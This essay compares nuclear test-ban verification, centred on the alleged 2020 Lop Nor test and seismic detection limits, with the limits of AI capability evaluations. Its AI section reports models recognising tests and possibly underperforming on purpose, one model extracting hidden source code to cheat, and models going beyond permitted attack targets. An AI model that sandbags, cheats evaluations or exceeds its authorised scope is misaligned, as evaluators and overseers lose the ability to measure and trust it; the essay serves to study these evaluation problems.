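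The CTBTO's reviewed bulletin lists only one event in this area that day, a magnitude 3.87 event 80 minutes later, at 10:38. Kitov considered it too strong to mistake for the alleged test. Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, evidently found the same event in the American catalogue, at magnitude 4.1 and about 200 kilometres from the site, and also dismissed it. They found no event at Lop Nor itself in the public databases, but this is weak evidence against a test because such catalogues often omit events as small as magnitude 2.75.

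Rodgers and Bermudez also compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They reasonably called the imagery inconclusive. Images taken three months apart can easily miss temporary activity, and an explosion of this size deep in a mountain need not disturb the surface. The test could also have taken place elsewhere on the very large site.

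They thought Lop Nor suited decoupling because it lies in a salt lake. But the tunnels they examined are in an area where China had tested before, and Liang describes the rock at the former test locations as granite or other hard types. A salt lake is also not necessarily a thick salt dome like the one in Mississippi. Unless China tested in a different part of the site, the factor of 20 to 40 for hard rock is the better guide.

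### How large it would have been

Yeaw said that if the device had been fully coupled in hard rock, the signal would correspond to a 10-ton nuclear explosion or 5 tons of conventional explosives. The conventional figure is lower because chemical explosives produce stronger seismic waves for the same energy. The standard formula for Lop Nor gives about 5 tons with a slope of 0.75 and 20 tons with a slope of 1.0. Osugi reports NORSAR's range as 3 to 15 tons, while Dando told NPR the yield might be tens of tons.

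The table shows what each estimate would become if the explosion had taken place in a cavity.

| Basis of the estimate | Fully coupled | With a factor of 20 to 40 | With a factor of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, slope of 0.75 | 5 tons | 100 to 200 tons | 350 tons |
| Yeaw | 10 tons | 200 to 400 tons | 700 tons |
| NORSAR, according to Osugi | 3 to 15 tons | 60 to 600 tons | 210 to 1,050 tons |
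| Formula, slope of 1.0 | 20 tons | 400 to 800 tons | 1,400 tons |

These figures are consistent with Dando's remark that a cavity could hide an explosion of hundreds of tons or even a kiloton. The signal sets an upper limit on the yield only if one knows how much the cavity muffled the explosion.

SWP multiplies Yeaw's figure of 10 tons by 20 to 40, "assuming that seismic decoupling occurred". It then argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. But this yield cannot be evidence of a hidden nuclear test, because calculating it requires assuming that China hid an explosion by decoupling it. Without that assumption, the same signal could come from 5 tons of chemical explosives or a small earthquake.

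Accusations of decoupling are generally hard to prove. If a cavity successfully muffled an explosion, the seismic signal would be weak, so almost any faint signal from the right area is consistent with a hidden test. Proving the accusation requires evidence, beyond the strength of the waves, that there was a cavity and that a nuclear device exploded in it.

DiNanno said that China had been preparing for tests of "hundreds of tons", but he did not say that the June 2020 explosion was one of them. Yeaw declined to say how large the alleged test was.

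### What could settle the question

The accusation may rest on stronger evidence than the seismic recording, as Ford believes, but when NPR asked Yeaw whether the government had other intelligence, he declined to answer. A signal from the right direction would be strong evidence if the government had already learned from another source that China planned a test on 22 June, but much weaker if analysts found the signal first and then looked for an explanation, because the region produces so many small events.

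The Washington Post reported on 9 March that American intelligence agencies believed China had carried out a series of very small tests in recent years, according to United24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban*. A series would make more sense than a single test, because a weapons programme usually needs more than one result. Outsiders cannot check whether there was a series, because the US government has publicly dated only one of the alleged tests.

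Radioactive gas would be much better evidence than a faint seismic signal, but Osugi notes that nobody has announced finding any. The United States has aircraft that collect air samples to check for it, and Science reports that officials have not revealed whether those samples, intercepted conversations or pictures of equipment support the claim. The lack of an announcement does not show that there was no gas, because the cavity might have contained it or the government might have kept the result secret.

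SWP calls the evidence inconclusive but thinks the accusation should be taken seriously, partly because China has offered no convincing alternative explanation. That reason is weak, since a government that had done nothing might also be unable to explain a tremor from six years earlier. But China could do more than deny the charge. Paul Richards told Science that Chinese seismologists surely have recordings from the country's dense network, which is largely closed to foreigners. Several good recordings from nearby would establish the tremor's location and probably show whether it was an explosion, but not whether the explosion was nuclear.

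Even if the treaty had been in force, inspectors would have needed a better location than the CTBTO has published. The largest circular search area allowed is about 36 kilometres across, too small to include both of the CTBTO's points. Any radioactive xenon or argon-37 has decayed, but gravity and electrical resistance surveys could still reveal a cavity. If a nuclear device exploded in it, drilling could still recover the longer-lived radioactive residue.

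## How sensitive verification must be

A competent state could probably hide a test of about 100 tons, even at a well-monitored site. Whether this makes the monitoring inadequate depends on what the state would learn from such a test. The National Research Council found in its 2012 review that this depends largely on how much the state has tested before.

### What a state learns at each yield

The table summarizes the committee's judgments. In an implosion weapon, conventional explosives squeeze the nuclear material from all sides. Boosting adds a little fusion fuel, which makes more of that material split, so a boosted weapon can be lighter for the same yield. A one-point safety test checks that a warhead will not produce a nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive goes off by accident at a single point.

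| Yield | What a less experienced state could do | What an experienced state could do as well | Chance of hiding the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 ton | Gain experience with weapons physics | Test one-point safety, validate some unboosted designs, settle some questions about its stockpile and computer codes | Likely to stay hidden |
| 1 to 100 tons | Test one-point safety, pursue unboosted designs | Develop low-yield weapons | May stay hidden, depending on the place |
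| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Pursue better implosion designs, gain confidence in certain small ones | Prove compact weapons of up to 1 kiloton, validate some untested implosion designs | Poor, but better with a cavity |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | Begin work on low-yield boosted weapons, eventually test some thermonuclear ones | Develop and fully test such weapons | Unlikely to stay hidden |
| Over 10 kilotons | Eventually develop full boosted and thermonuclear weapons | Develop new types of these, and advanced strategic weapons | None |

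Hydronuclear tests belong in the first row. American officials have used the term for yields below 2 kilograms of TNT equivalent, and Russian officials for yields up to 100 kilograms. The United States carried out 46 such tests during a moratorium between 1958 and 1961, because designers had found possible one-point safety problems in weapons already in production. The tests used less nuclear material than a real warhead contains and added more in small steps. The largest nuclear energy release was below 5 grams of TNT equivalent.

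The Soviet Union carried out about 90 hydronuclear experiments and used them more widely. Some measured how plutonium and uranium behave under extreme pressure and heat, and contributed directly to weapons development. The committee therefore thought such tests could help Russia maintain or modernise its stockpile but were unlikely to give it new strategic capabilities. The American laboratory directors told the committee they would rather spend the money on modelling and experiments without a nuclear yield.

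Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, goes further in *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* (2019), writing that very small explosions are not militarily useful to states with long testing experience. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, also doubted their military significance, though he thought Russia might use them to make its existing weapons safer and more reliable. Hecker's view fits the 2012 findings better, because the committee saw some benefit for Russia.

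Small tests would help a country new to nuclear weapons less than an experienced one. According to the National Research Council, a country with modest industry and no testing experience could confidently build a simple unboosted bomb without any test if it had enough fissile material. Hydronuclear tests would use up some of this scarce material. The committee thought such a country would be more tempted to conduct a single test of several kilotons to prove that its weapon worked. Developing a modern thermonuclear weapon would require tests of that size, which monitoring would probably detect even if the country tried to hide them.

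The concern about small hidden tests therefore applies mainly to Russia and China. The committee believes that even these two countries would need several multi-kiloton tests before they could rely on a strategic weapon outside the range of designs they have already tested.

### The objection that small tests matter

In 2009 the Republican appointees to a congressional commission on nuclear strategy, led by James Schlesinger, argued that small Russian tests were a real danger. As Kimball reports, they feared that American "relative understanding of these capabilities would fall further behind over time", which would make it harder to deter tactical threats against allies. They had battlefield weapons in mind, for which a low yield may be an advantage.

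The committee's table partly supports this objection. With tests of 100 tons to 1 kiloton, an experienced state could validate implosion designs it had never tested, and a cavity improves its chances of hiding tests in that range. The objection may be stronger for China than the committee allowed. The committee placed China among the experienced states, but Liang counts only 45 Chinese tests, against more than 1,000 American ones. If a state can trust only designs close to those it has tested, China has fewer to choose from than the United States and more to gain from another test.

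American officials say China has prepared for nuclear tests with yields of hundreds of tons. In *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (Brumfiel, 2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment suggests that China may be checking the safety of its warheads. A warhead that failed a safety test could explode with a yield of a few hundred tons, so the tester would have to prepare for that. Panda's less benign explanation is that China may be developing a new warhead, perhaps for hypersonic missiles.

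In response to the worry about battlefield weapons, the committee argued that Russia could almost certainly build new low-yield weapons from old designs without testing them, so the threat to its neighbours would exist with or without the ban. The United States could draw on its own test experience to respond. A National Academies brief adds that the country already has, or could produce, weapons of equal or greater capability.

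This shows only that secret tests would not force the United States to resume its own. The sceptics' broader objection is that a rival could still gain something from a secret test, even if the United States had no need to test in response. That objection is strongest for Chinese tests with yields of hundreds of tons and weakest for hydronuclear tests by countries new to nuclear weapons.

### From "adequate" to "effective"

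Governments had faced this problem with earlier treaties. During the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union in the 1970s, American officials promised "adequate" verification. They meant that the United States would notice cheating large enough to threaten its security, and notice it in time to respond.

President Reagan's administration preferred the word "effective", which sounded stricter. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, defines effective verification as being sure that the other side has not exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way" and being able to detect such a violation in time to respond. This is almost the same test as in the SALT years. The means of checking changed more, because the INF Treaty allowed American inspectors to count Soviet missiles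 on site.

Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior arms control adviser, applied this standard when he defended the INF Treaty before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 28 January 1988. He conceded that the Soviet Union might hide some missiles but said it could keep a secret force large enough to matter "only at great cost and risk" (Belcher, *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, 1988). William Colby, a former CIA director, told the same committee the next month that the Soviet Union could hide a few weapons but not "an effective military force" (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

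Critics doubted that such a standard protected anyone. *The Verification Issue*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, argues that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant. Its main examples are the SS-25 missile and a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, which it says violated the SALT II and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties, respectively. American officials had detected both but could not agree on how to respond. The radar also shows that legal and military significance can differ widely, since a government could be certain that the radar was illegal and still doubt that it would help shoot down missiles.

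In 1999 the test ban's supporters judged it by the standard Nitze had used. Kyl said he accepted that standard, but he defined a significant test so broadly that he was in effect judging the monitoring by whether it could verify the treaty's limit of zero yield. Suppose both sides had agreed that the United States would detect every Russian test above 100 tons and none below. Supporters would have called this effective verification because Russia could not develop a new strategic weapon with tests that small, but Kyl would have called it a failure because Russia could still carry out hydronuclear tests. Better seismometers would not have resolved this disagreement unless they could detect tests of any yield.

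The supporters' standard suits missiles better than tests. A single hidden missile adds little to a large arsenal, and a hidden force needs bases, crews and exercises that inspectors might notice. A test produces knowledge, which the state keeps and can easily conceal. The National Research Council accepts that a single test can be valuable, for example to confirm that engineers have fixed a serious fault in a warhead. But a state would need a series of tests to develop a new type of strategic weapon, and each one would give the monitors another chance to detect a violation.

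### How the chance of detection adds up

A cautious tester has to stay well below the published detection threshold. At the committee's threshold of 90 to 220 tons for Asia, Europe and North Africa, the IMS would detect nine out of ten unmuffled tests. To have a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection, a tester would have to stay below about 35 tons where seismic waves travel well, or 90 tons where they travel poorly. The network therefore deters a cautious state from testing even at yields well below its threshold, although a state that does not mind suspicion may accept a higher chance of detection.

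The risk grows if the state tests repeatedly. If each test has a probability p of detection, and the tests are independent, the probability of detecting at least one of n tests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the network had a 30 per cent chance of detecting each test, a state that conducted five tests would have a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵) of evading detection every time, so the network would have an 83 per cent chance of detecting at least one.

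| Chance of detecting each test | One test | Three tests | Five tests | Ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% |

A network that usually misses a single small test may still be quite likely to detect at least one test in a series. This is the best argument for tolerating a high detection threshold, but it assumes that the chance of detecting each test is independent of the others, which is doubtful. A state would probably use the same site, the same kind of cavity and the same team each time. If the cavity muffles the first explosion well, similar cavities will probably muffle the later ones too.

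Suppose that a cavity is equally likely to work well or badly, and that the chance of detecting each test is 10 per cent if it works well and 50 per cent if it works badly. The average chance of detecting a single test is still 30 per cent, but the chance of detecting at least one of five falls from 83 to 69 per cent. If a cavity either hid every test or hid none, the chance of detecting at least one of five would be 30 per cent, the same as for a single test.

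Repeated testing can also expose a state, because one good recording gives analysts a template for finding its other tests, even in old data. A state that fears this may stop after its first test, and would then lack the series it needs for a new weapon.

Over a series of tests, the chance of identifying at least one rises more slowly than the chance of detecting one. If analysts could identify only a third of the tests they detected, a 30 per cent chance of detecting each test would mean a 10 per cent chance of identifying it. Over five independent tests, the chance of identifying at least one would then be 41 per cent, about half the chance of detecting at least one.

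### What an ambiguous finding permits

A government could catch more violations if it treated every suspicious signal as a test, but it would then accuse innocent states more often. Suppose it believes that one in 20 small events at a certain test site is a nuclear test, and its analysts find that a new event has a feature five times as likely in a test as in the other small events there. The odds of a test rise from 1:19 to 5:19, or a probability of about 21 per cent. For the probability to reach 95 per cent, the feature would have to be 361 times as likely in a test.

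How sure a government needs to be depends on what it intends to do. Let H be the harm from ignoring a real violation, and F the harm from responding to one that never happened. If a response would undo the harm of a real violation, it is worthwhile when the probability of a violation exceeds

F / (F + H).

Asking for a visit to the site does little damage if the suspicion is wrong. If that damage is a ninth of the harm from ignoring a real test, a 10 per cent probability that the event was a test is enough to justify asking. Resuming nuclear tests requires much stronger evidence. If doing so wrongly would cause four times the harm of ignoring a small test, the government should be more than 80 per cent sure that a test took place. The event in the example would then justify a request for a visit, but not a return to testing.

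Resuming tests by mistake could do considerable harm. The National Research Council expected that a general return to full-yield testing would create new strategic threats to the United States from Russia, China and states new to nuclear weapons. Jeffrey Lewis told Brumfiel that he saw "no real stopping point" once states began conducting larger and larger tests. Someone who thinks that small secret tests are valuable will set H higher and accept weaker evidence. Much of the dispute over the June 2020 event is about such judgments, because nobody disputes that the signal was weak.

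Officials can make an ambiguous finding more useful by stating how confident they are. In June 2019, two weeks after Robert Ashley said that Russia was "probably" not keeping to zero yield, his agency said without qualification that Russia had conducted tests with a nuclear yield. Kimball objects that the agency gave no level of confidence. Without one, other governments could not tell whether the evidence had improved or only the wording had changed.

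Once the treaty is in force, an on-site inspection could clarify some ambiguous findings. The National Research Council thought inspectors would very probably find evidence of an explosion above about 100 tons if they knew fairly precisely where to look and the host did not obstruct them. They might find no evidence of a smaller test, and a failed inspection could make a guilty state look innocent. According to the National Academies brief, even a clear finding would create a technical need for new American tests mainly if a rival's activities required the United States to develop a type of weapon it had never tested.

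### Making the zero limit checkable

Distant instruments cannot verify the limit of zero, but people and instruments at the test sites might come closer to doing so. Russia and the United States both carry out subcritical experiments in tunnels at their old test sites, where a hydronuclear test would look much the same from outside. Kimball proposes that each country let the other's technical experts visit. In 2002 Igor Sergeev, a Russian presidential adviser, suggested going further by exchanging geological data and the results of certain experiments, and by installing extra sensors. Russia hoped to arrange this after the United States had ratified the treaty and it had entered into force, but neither has happened and the measures were not adopted.

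Site visits alone would prove little, because visitors would see only what the host country chose to show them and could not tell from an empty tunnel how much energy the last experiment had released. The National Research Council warned that even continuous on-site monitoring might not distinguish a hydronuclear test from a subcritical one. Inspectors would need to measure something that the nuclear reaction leaves behind.

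One candidate is the steel vessel in which such experiments take place. After an experiment, the vessel's inner wall carries plutonium and radioactive fission products. Both emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, and some of these pass through the steel. A larger yield leaves more fission products for each atom of plutonium, so inspectors could estimate the yield by comparing the two sets of gamma rays. But a yield equivalent to 1 kilogram of TNT from 1 kilogram of plutonium gives the same ratio as a yield equivalent to 3 kilograms of TNT from 3 kilograms of plutonium, and the inspectors may not know how much plutonium the host used. The thickness of the steel and the time since the experiment also affect the measurement.

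de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy*, used machine learning to deal with these unknowns. They simulated 66 million measurements, varying the yield, the mass of plutonium, the thickness of the vessel and the delay, and trained a model on the ratios between gamma-ray signals. The simulated detector stood 20 centimetres from the vessel, and most of the results assume that it measured for 24 hours, between a month and a year after the experiment.

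For yields between 1 gram and 100 kilograms, the model's estimates were wrong by 12.4 per cent on average. It could also judge whether a yield exceeded a chosen limit. With the limit at 10 kilograms, it missed 2 per cent of violations at 13 kilograms and wrongly flagged 13 per cent of legal experiments at 9 kilograms. These figures all come from simulations, and nobody has tried the method on a real test vessel. The model also did badly in conditions outside its training range.

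A more basic difficulty is that the treaty's limit concerns the chain reaction, while the gamma rays reveal only the yield. The number of neutrons N in the plutonium changes according to

dN/dt = α(t) N.

The experiment is supercritical if α ever rises above zero. The total yield depends on both α and the number of fissions started by an outside neutron source, so a subcritical experiment with a strong source could release as much energy as a slightly supercritical one with a weak source. According to de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues, only a yield above a few tens of grams proves that an experiment was supercritical. For smaller yields, inspectors would need to know more about how the host had set up the experiment.

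Neutrino detectors would reveal less about a weapon's design, because they can stand completely apart from the experiment. Fission products emit neutrinos, which pass through rock and steel almost unhindered. Benevides Rodrigues, Bowden and colleagues (2026), in *Neutrino monitoring of explosions for excluding fission yield*, calculated which fission yields a detector could rule out if it recorded nothing in the ten seconds after an explosion. If a yield would produce three signals on average, the chance of recording none is e⁻³, or about 5 per cent, so recording none would exclude that yield with 95 per cent confidence.

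The method works for large chemical explosions at a declared time and place. A detector with an active mass of about 10 tons, placed about 20 metres away, could show that a 10-ton explosion was not entirely nuclear. To show that fission supplied no more than 1 per cent of the energy, the detector would need an active mass of a thousand tons or more and would have to be about half as far away. Such a detector could reassure other governments about experiments like the American tunnel explosion of September 2026.

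The method is impractical for subcritical experiments. Excluding a yield of even 1 kilogram would take a detector of about 500,000 tons, more than twice the mass of the largest now under construction, and the line between subcritical and supercritical experiments can lie below 1 gram. Distance is also a serious limit. A detector 100 kilometres away would need a mass of more than a million tons to exclude a fission yield of 1 kiloton.

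Both methods require the host's cooperation and check only the experiments it declares. A state could show inspectors a clean vessel and use another one elsewhere. Regular access would still make cheating harder, since the state would have to build and staff a second, secret facility.

de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues suggest that a small yield limit might work better than zero, because inspectors could measure it. During the treaty negotiations the United States had proposed 1.8 kilograms and Britain 45, before both accepted zero. The choice of number would matter a great deal. The Soviet Union capped its experiments on the properties of plutonium and uranium at about 1 kilogram, so the American proposal would have allowed them all. A limit of 1 gram would have been much stricter, and the researchers are fairly confident that it would prevent inexperienced states from developing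 new warheads. They are unsure how far it would restrain the established nuclear powers.

States could also keep the legal ban at zero yield but have inspectors report a violation only above a measurable yield. This would not legalise any tests, but experiments just below the reporting limit would remain unverified.

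## What AI capability evaluations can fail to detect

Companies and governments that test artificial intelligence face a problem similar to that of the treaty's monitors. They want to know whether an AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do something dangerous, for example break into a company's network without human help. They run capability evaluations, in which they give the model tasks and record which ones it completes. The equivalent of the IMS's detection threshold would be the weakest dangerous capability that an evaluation reliably reveals.

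A detection threshold is harder to state for AI than for nuclear tests because dangerous abilities have no common unit like the kiloton. The closest substitute is the time a skilled person needs to complete a task.

### How an evaluation reaches a verdict

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures models in this unit. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its procedure. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and records how long their successful attempts take. It connects each new model to a scaffold, software that lets the model use tools and work through many steps. METR then tries out the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks and fixes faults unrelated to the model's ability. This process, called elicitation, aims to bring out the model's full ability.

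METR then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. Each run has a limit on time and on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Afterwards, reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated or did not have enough tokens.

From the results METR estimates how the chance of success p falls as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time when t equals h, so h is its 50 per cent time horizon. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model completes 80 per cent of half-hour tasks, half of two-hour tasks and one in ten 18-hour tasks. An attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success in ten, so a two-hour horizon can understate the danger.

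Evaluators compare a model's result with a level they consider dangerous, and they miss a danger if they place the model below that level when it is really above it. METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on earlier models. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes), in line with the existing trend. OpenAI has its own thresholds, called High and Critical, for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that speeds up AI research.

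### Too few attempts

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

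If the model's true success rate was 30 per cent, the chance of all ten attempts failing was only 2.8 per cent (0.7¹⁰). With three attempts it would have been 34 per cent, and evaluators could easily have concluded that no model was able to carry out the attack. The table shows which success rates a run of failures can rule out. Its last column gives the success rate at which a model would have a 5 per cent chance of failing every attempt.

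| Attempts, all failed | Chance of this if the true rate is 30% | Chance of this if the true rate is 5% | Highest plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 86% | 63% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 60% | 26% |
| 30 | 0.002% | 21% | 9.5% |
| 300 | Practically none | Practically none | 1% |

Thirty failures in a row are still consistent with a success rate of nearly 10 per cent. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent takes about 300 attempts, which is expensive when each one is a long simulated attack.

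A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). The success rate seems to have doubled from 3 in 10, but ten attempts are too few to be sure. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent, and six with 26 to 88 per cent. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would lead by three or more about 18 per cent of the time by chance.

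Evaluators can learn more from a small number of attempts by counting partial progress. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model that never finished the attack, completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, and the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22. Evaluators who tracked these averages would have had some warning before the first full success.

The calculations in the table assume that attempts are independent, but they often are not. METR found that on tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task that the model always fails provides no new information.

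Results from SRE-Bench, a test of analysing software without its source code, show the same pattern. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 per cent of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7 per cent within four. If every attempt at every task had an independent 55.9 per cent chance of success, it would have solved about 96 per cent within four. Evaluators therefore need many different tasks as well as many attempts. Similarly, several hidden nuclear tests in similar cavities give monitors less information than the same number of independent tests.

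### Weak elicitation

A model can also fail a task because evaluators allowed it too few tokens. In its main series of short cybersecurity tasks, AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare results over several years. AISI says this limit understates what the models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the limit, and all six on every attempt without it.

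AISI allowed 100 million tokens in its simulated attacks, and performance was still rising when the models reached that limit. A determined attacker could pay for more. The "3 of 10" result therefore describes only one version of the model with a particular scaffold and budget.

AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", includes systems that control industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete the attack on it. The model got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial systems, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. A month later, a newer version of the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which justified the warning. AISI noted that its estimates can change considerably with a later version of the same model, so an evaluation can be out of date before the developer announces a new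 product.

### Tasks unlike real use

Many tests are easier than the real world. AISI's test networks had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the model's success shows only that it can attack small, weakly defended systems. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers a computer can check, which ordinary work often lacks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents, models that work through tasks on their own, succeed at tasks in its own research. It puts their success rate on tasks of two to four hours at 23 per cent in March 2026 and 46 per cent in October. In November METR added much longer tasks to its tests. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks of about a working week. That is roughly ten times as long as the tasks OpenAI's agents completed about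 half the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that test-based forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice.

For its November update, METR also tested models on work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

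These differences mostly lead to false alarms, because the model looks more capable in a test than it is at work. Misses are more likely when evaluators test the wrong skill. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, but in only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run one. An average of the two would hide the strong ability. According to METR (2026), time horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude, so a reassuring result in software is weak evidence about biology. A person working with a model may also succeed where the model alone fails, which a test of the model alone would not reveal.

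### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas a seismic wave is the same whether or not anyone records it. METR (2026) saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment during testing. OpenAI found more signs of awareness of being tested in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to its November 2026 safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

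Outside testers disagreed about how good GPT-6.2 Astra was at biology. Sequitur Research found large improvements over the earlier model, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. A model that recognises a test could deliberately perform below its ability, as thezvi suspects happened here, and giving it more attempts would not correct the result. The groups also ran different tests, which alone could explain the disagreement.

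When models can tell they are being tested, good results also become harder to interpret. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a very difficult or impossible task would go beyond the targets it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. This may be real progress, but METR had warned after testing GPT-5.6 Sol that a sharp drop in open misbehaviour could mean that models had learned to avoid detection. A clean result would then be as ambiguous as a lack of xenon after an underground explosion.

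### The upper limit of measurement

Evaluations have an upper limit as well. Since May 2026 METR has warned that its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite", referring to the tasks it used before the November update. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that to measure a model, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. When a model solves nearly every task, the tests show that its time horizon is long but not how long.

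GPT-5.6 Sol was especially difficult to measure because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways, each treating the cheating runs differently, and considered none of the results robust. The table compares these results with METR's estimates for earlier models.

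| Model | Estimated horizon | Uncertainty range | Top of the range divided by the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 hours | 1.25 to 5.8 hours | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20.4 hours | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | About 880 |
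| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given | |

Near the limit, small choices in the analysis have large effects. When METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 without the tasks whose details were public, it fell from 12 hours to about 7. When METR instead counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this change improved the model's results. A few odd failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and extended it towards longer tasks.

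The figures for how long tasks take humans are also rough. METR thinks 80 per cent of its estimates for tasks nobody had timed are within a factor of four of the true length. It also thinks the longest tasks are probably shorter than it assumes, which would mean its time horizon estimates for the best models are too high.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other test scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested it was not far ahead of existing models. That was reasonable, but a trend is least useful for spotting a model that departs from it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought her software forecasts were much too low, as she writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

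### Are more capable models harder to measure?

AI evaluation is only partly the reverse of seismic monitoring, because calling it the reverse confuses detecting something with measuring its size. A larger explosion sends out stronger waves and is easier to detect, while a more capable model exceeds the range that a test can measure and may be better at recognising tests.

North Korea's largest nuclear test, in 2017, was the easiest to detect, yet estimates of its yield ran from 120 to 290 kilotons. Strong AI models are likewise easy to detect, even when their capabilities are hard to measure precisely. A model that completes a 32-step network attack is better at hacking than one that cannot, whatever their exact time horizons. If the dangerous level were a horizon of four hours, the range for Claude Opus 4.6 would lie entirely above it, so the width of that range would not matter. The upper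 limit causes evaluations to miss dangerous capabilities only when the dangerous level is near or above it.

Weaker models can be hard to measure too. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Both problems come from the choice of tasks, whatever the model's ability.

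Evaluators can also raise the limit by adding harder tasks, as METR did in November. They have to keep doing this as models improve, whereas a seismometer still works when someone builds a bigger bomb. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they also write in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, so that test can no longer show whether a later model is better.

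The contrast holds up best where a model's behaviour interferes with the measurement. Evaluators have less reason to trust a low score from a model that is better at recognising tests, and making the tasks harder does not solve that problem.

### How developers act on uncertain results

A developer can treat a dangerous capability as absent until a test demonstrates it, or as present until tests rule it out. The second, precautionary rule requires far more evidence of safety. Suppose a model has failed all 30 attempts at a dangerous task. A developer following the first rule would call the model safe, but one following the precautionary rule would do so only if a success rate of nearly 10 per cent were harmless, because 30 failures cannot rule out a rate that high.

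OpenAI showed some of this caution with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. It rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, and High for biology and chemistry and for AI self-improvement. It also began preparing for a model that reaches Critical in biology, by working out four scenarios in more detail, without waiting for a test to show that a model had reached that level. However, thezvi doubts that the tests settle whether GPT-6.2 Astra already has.

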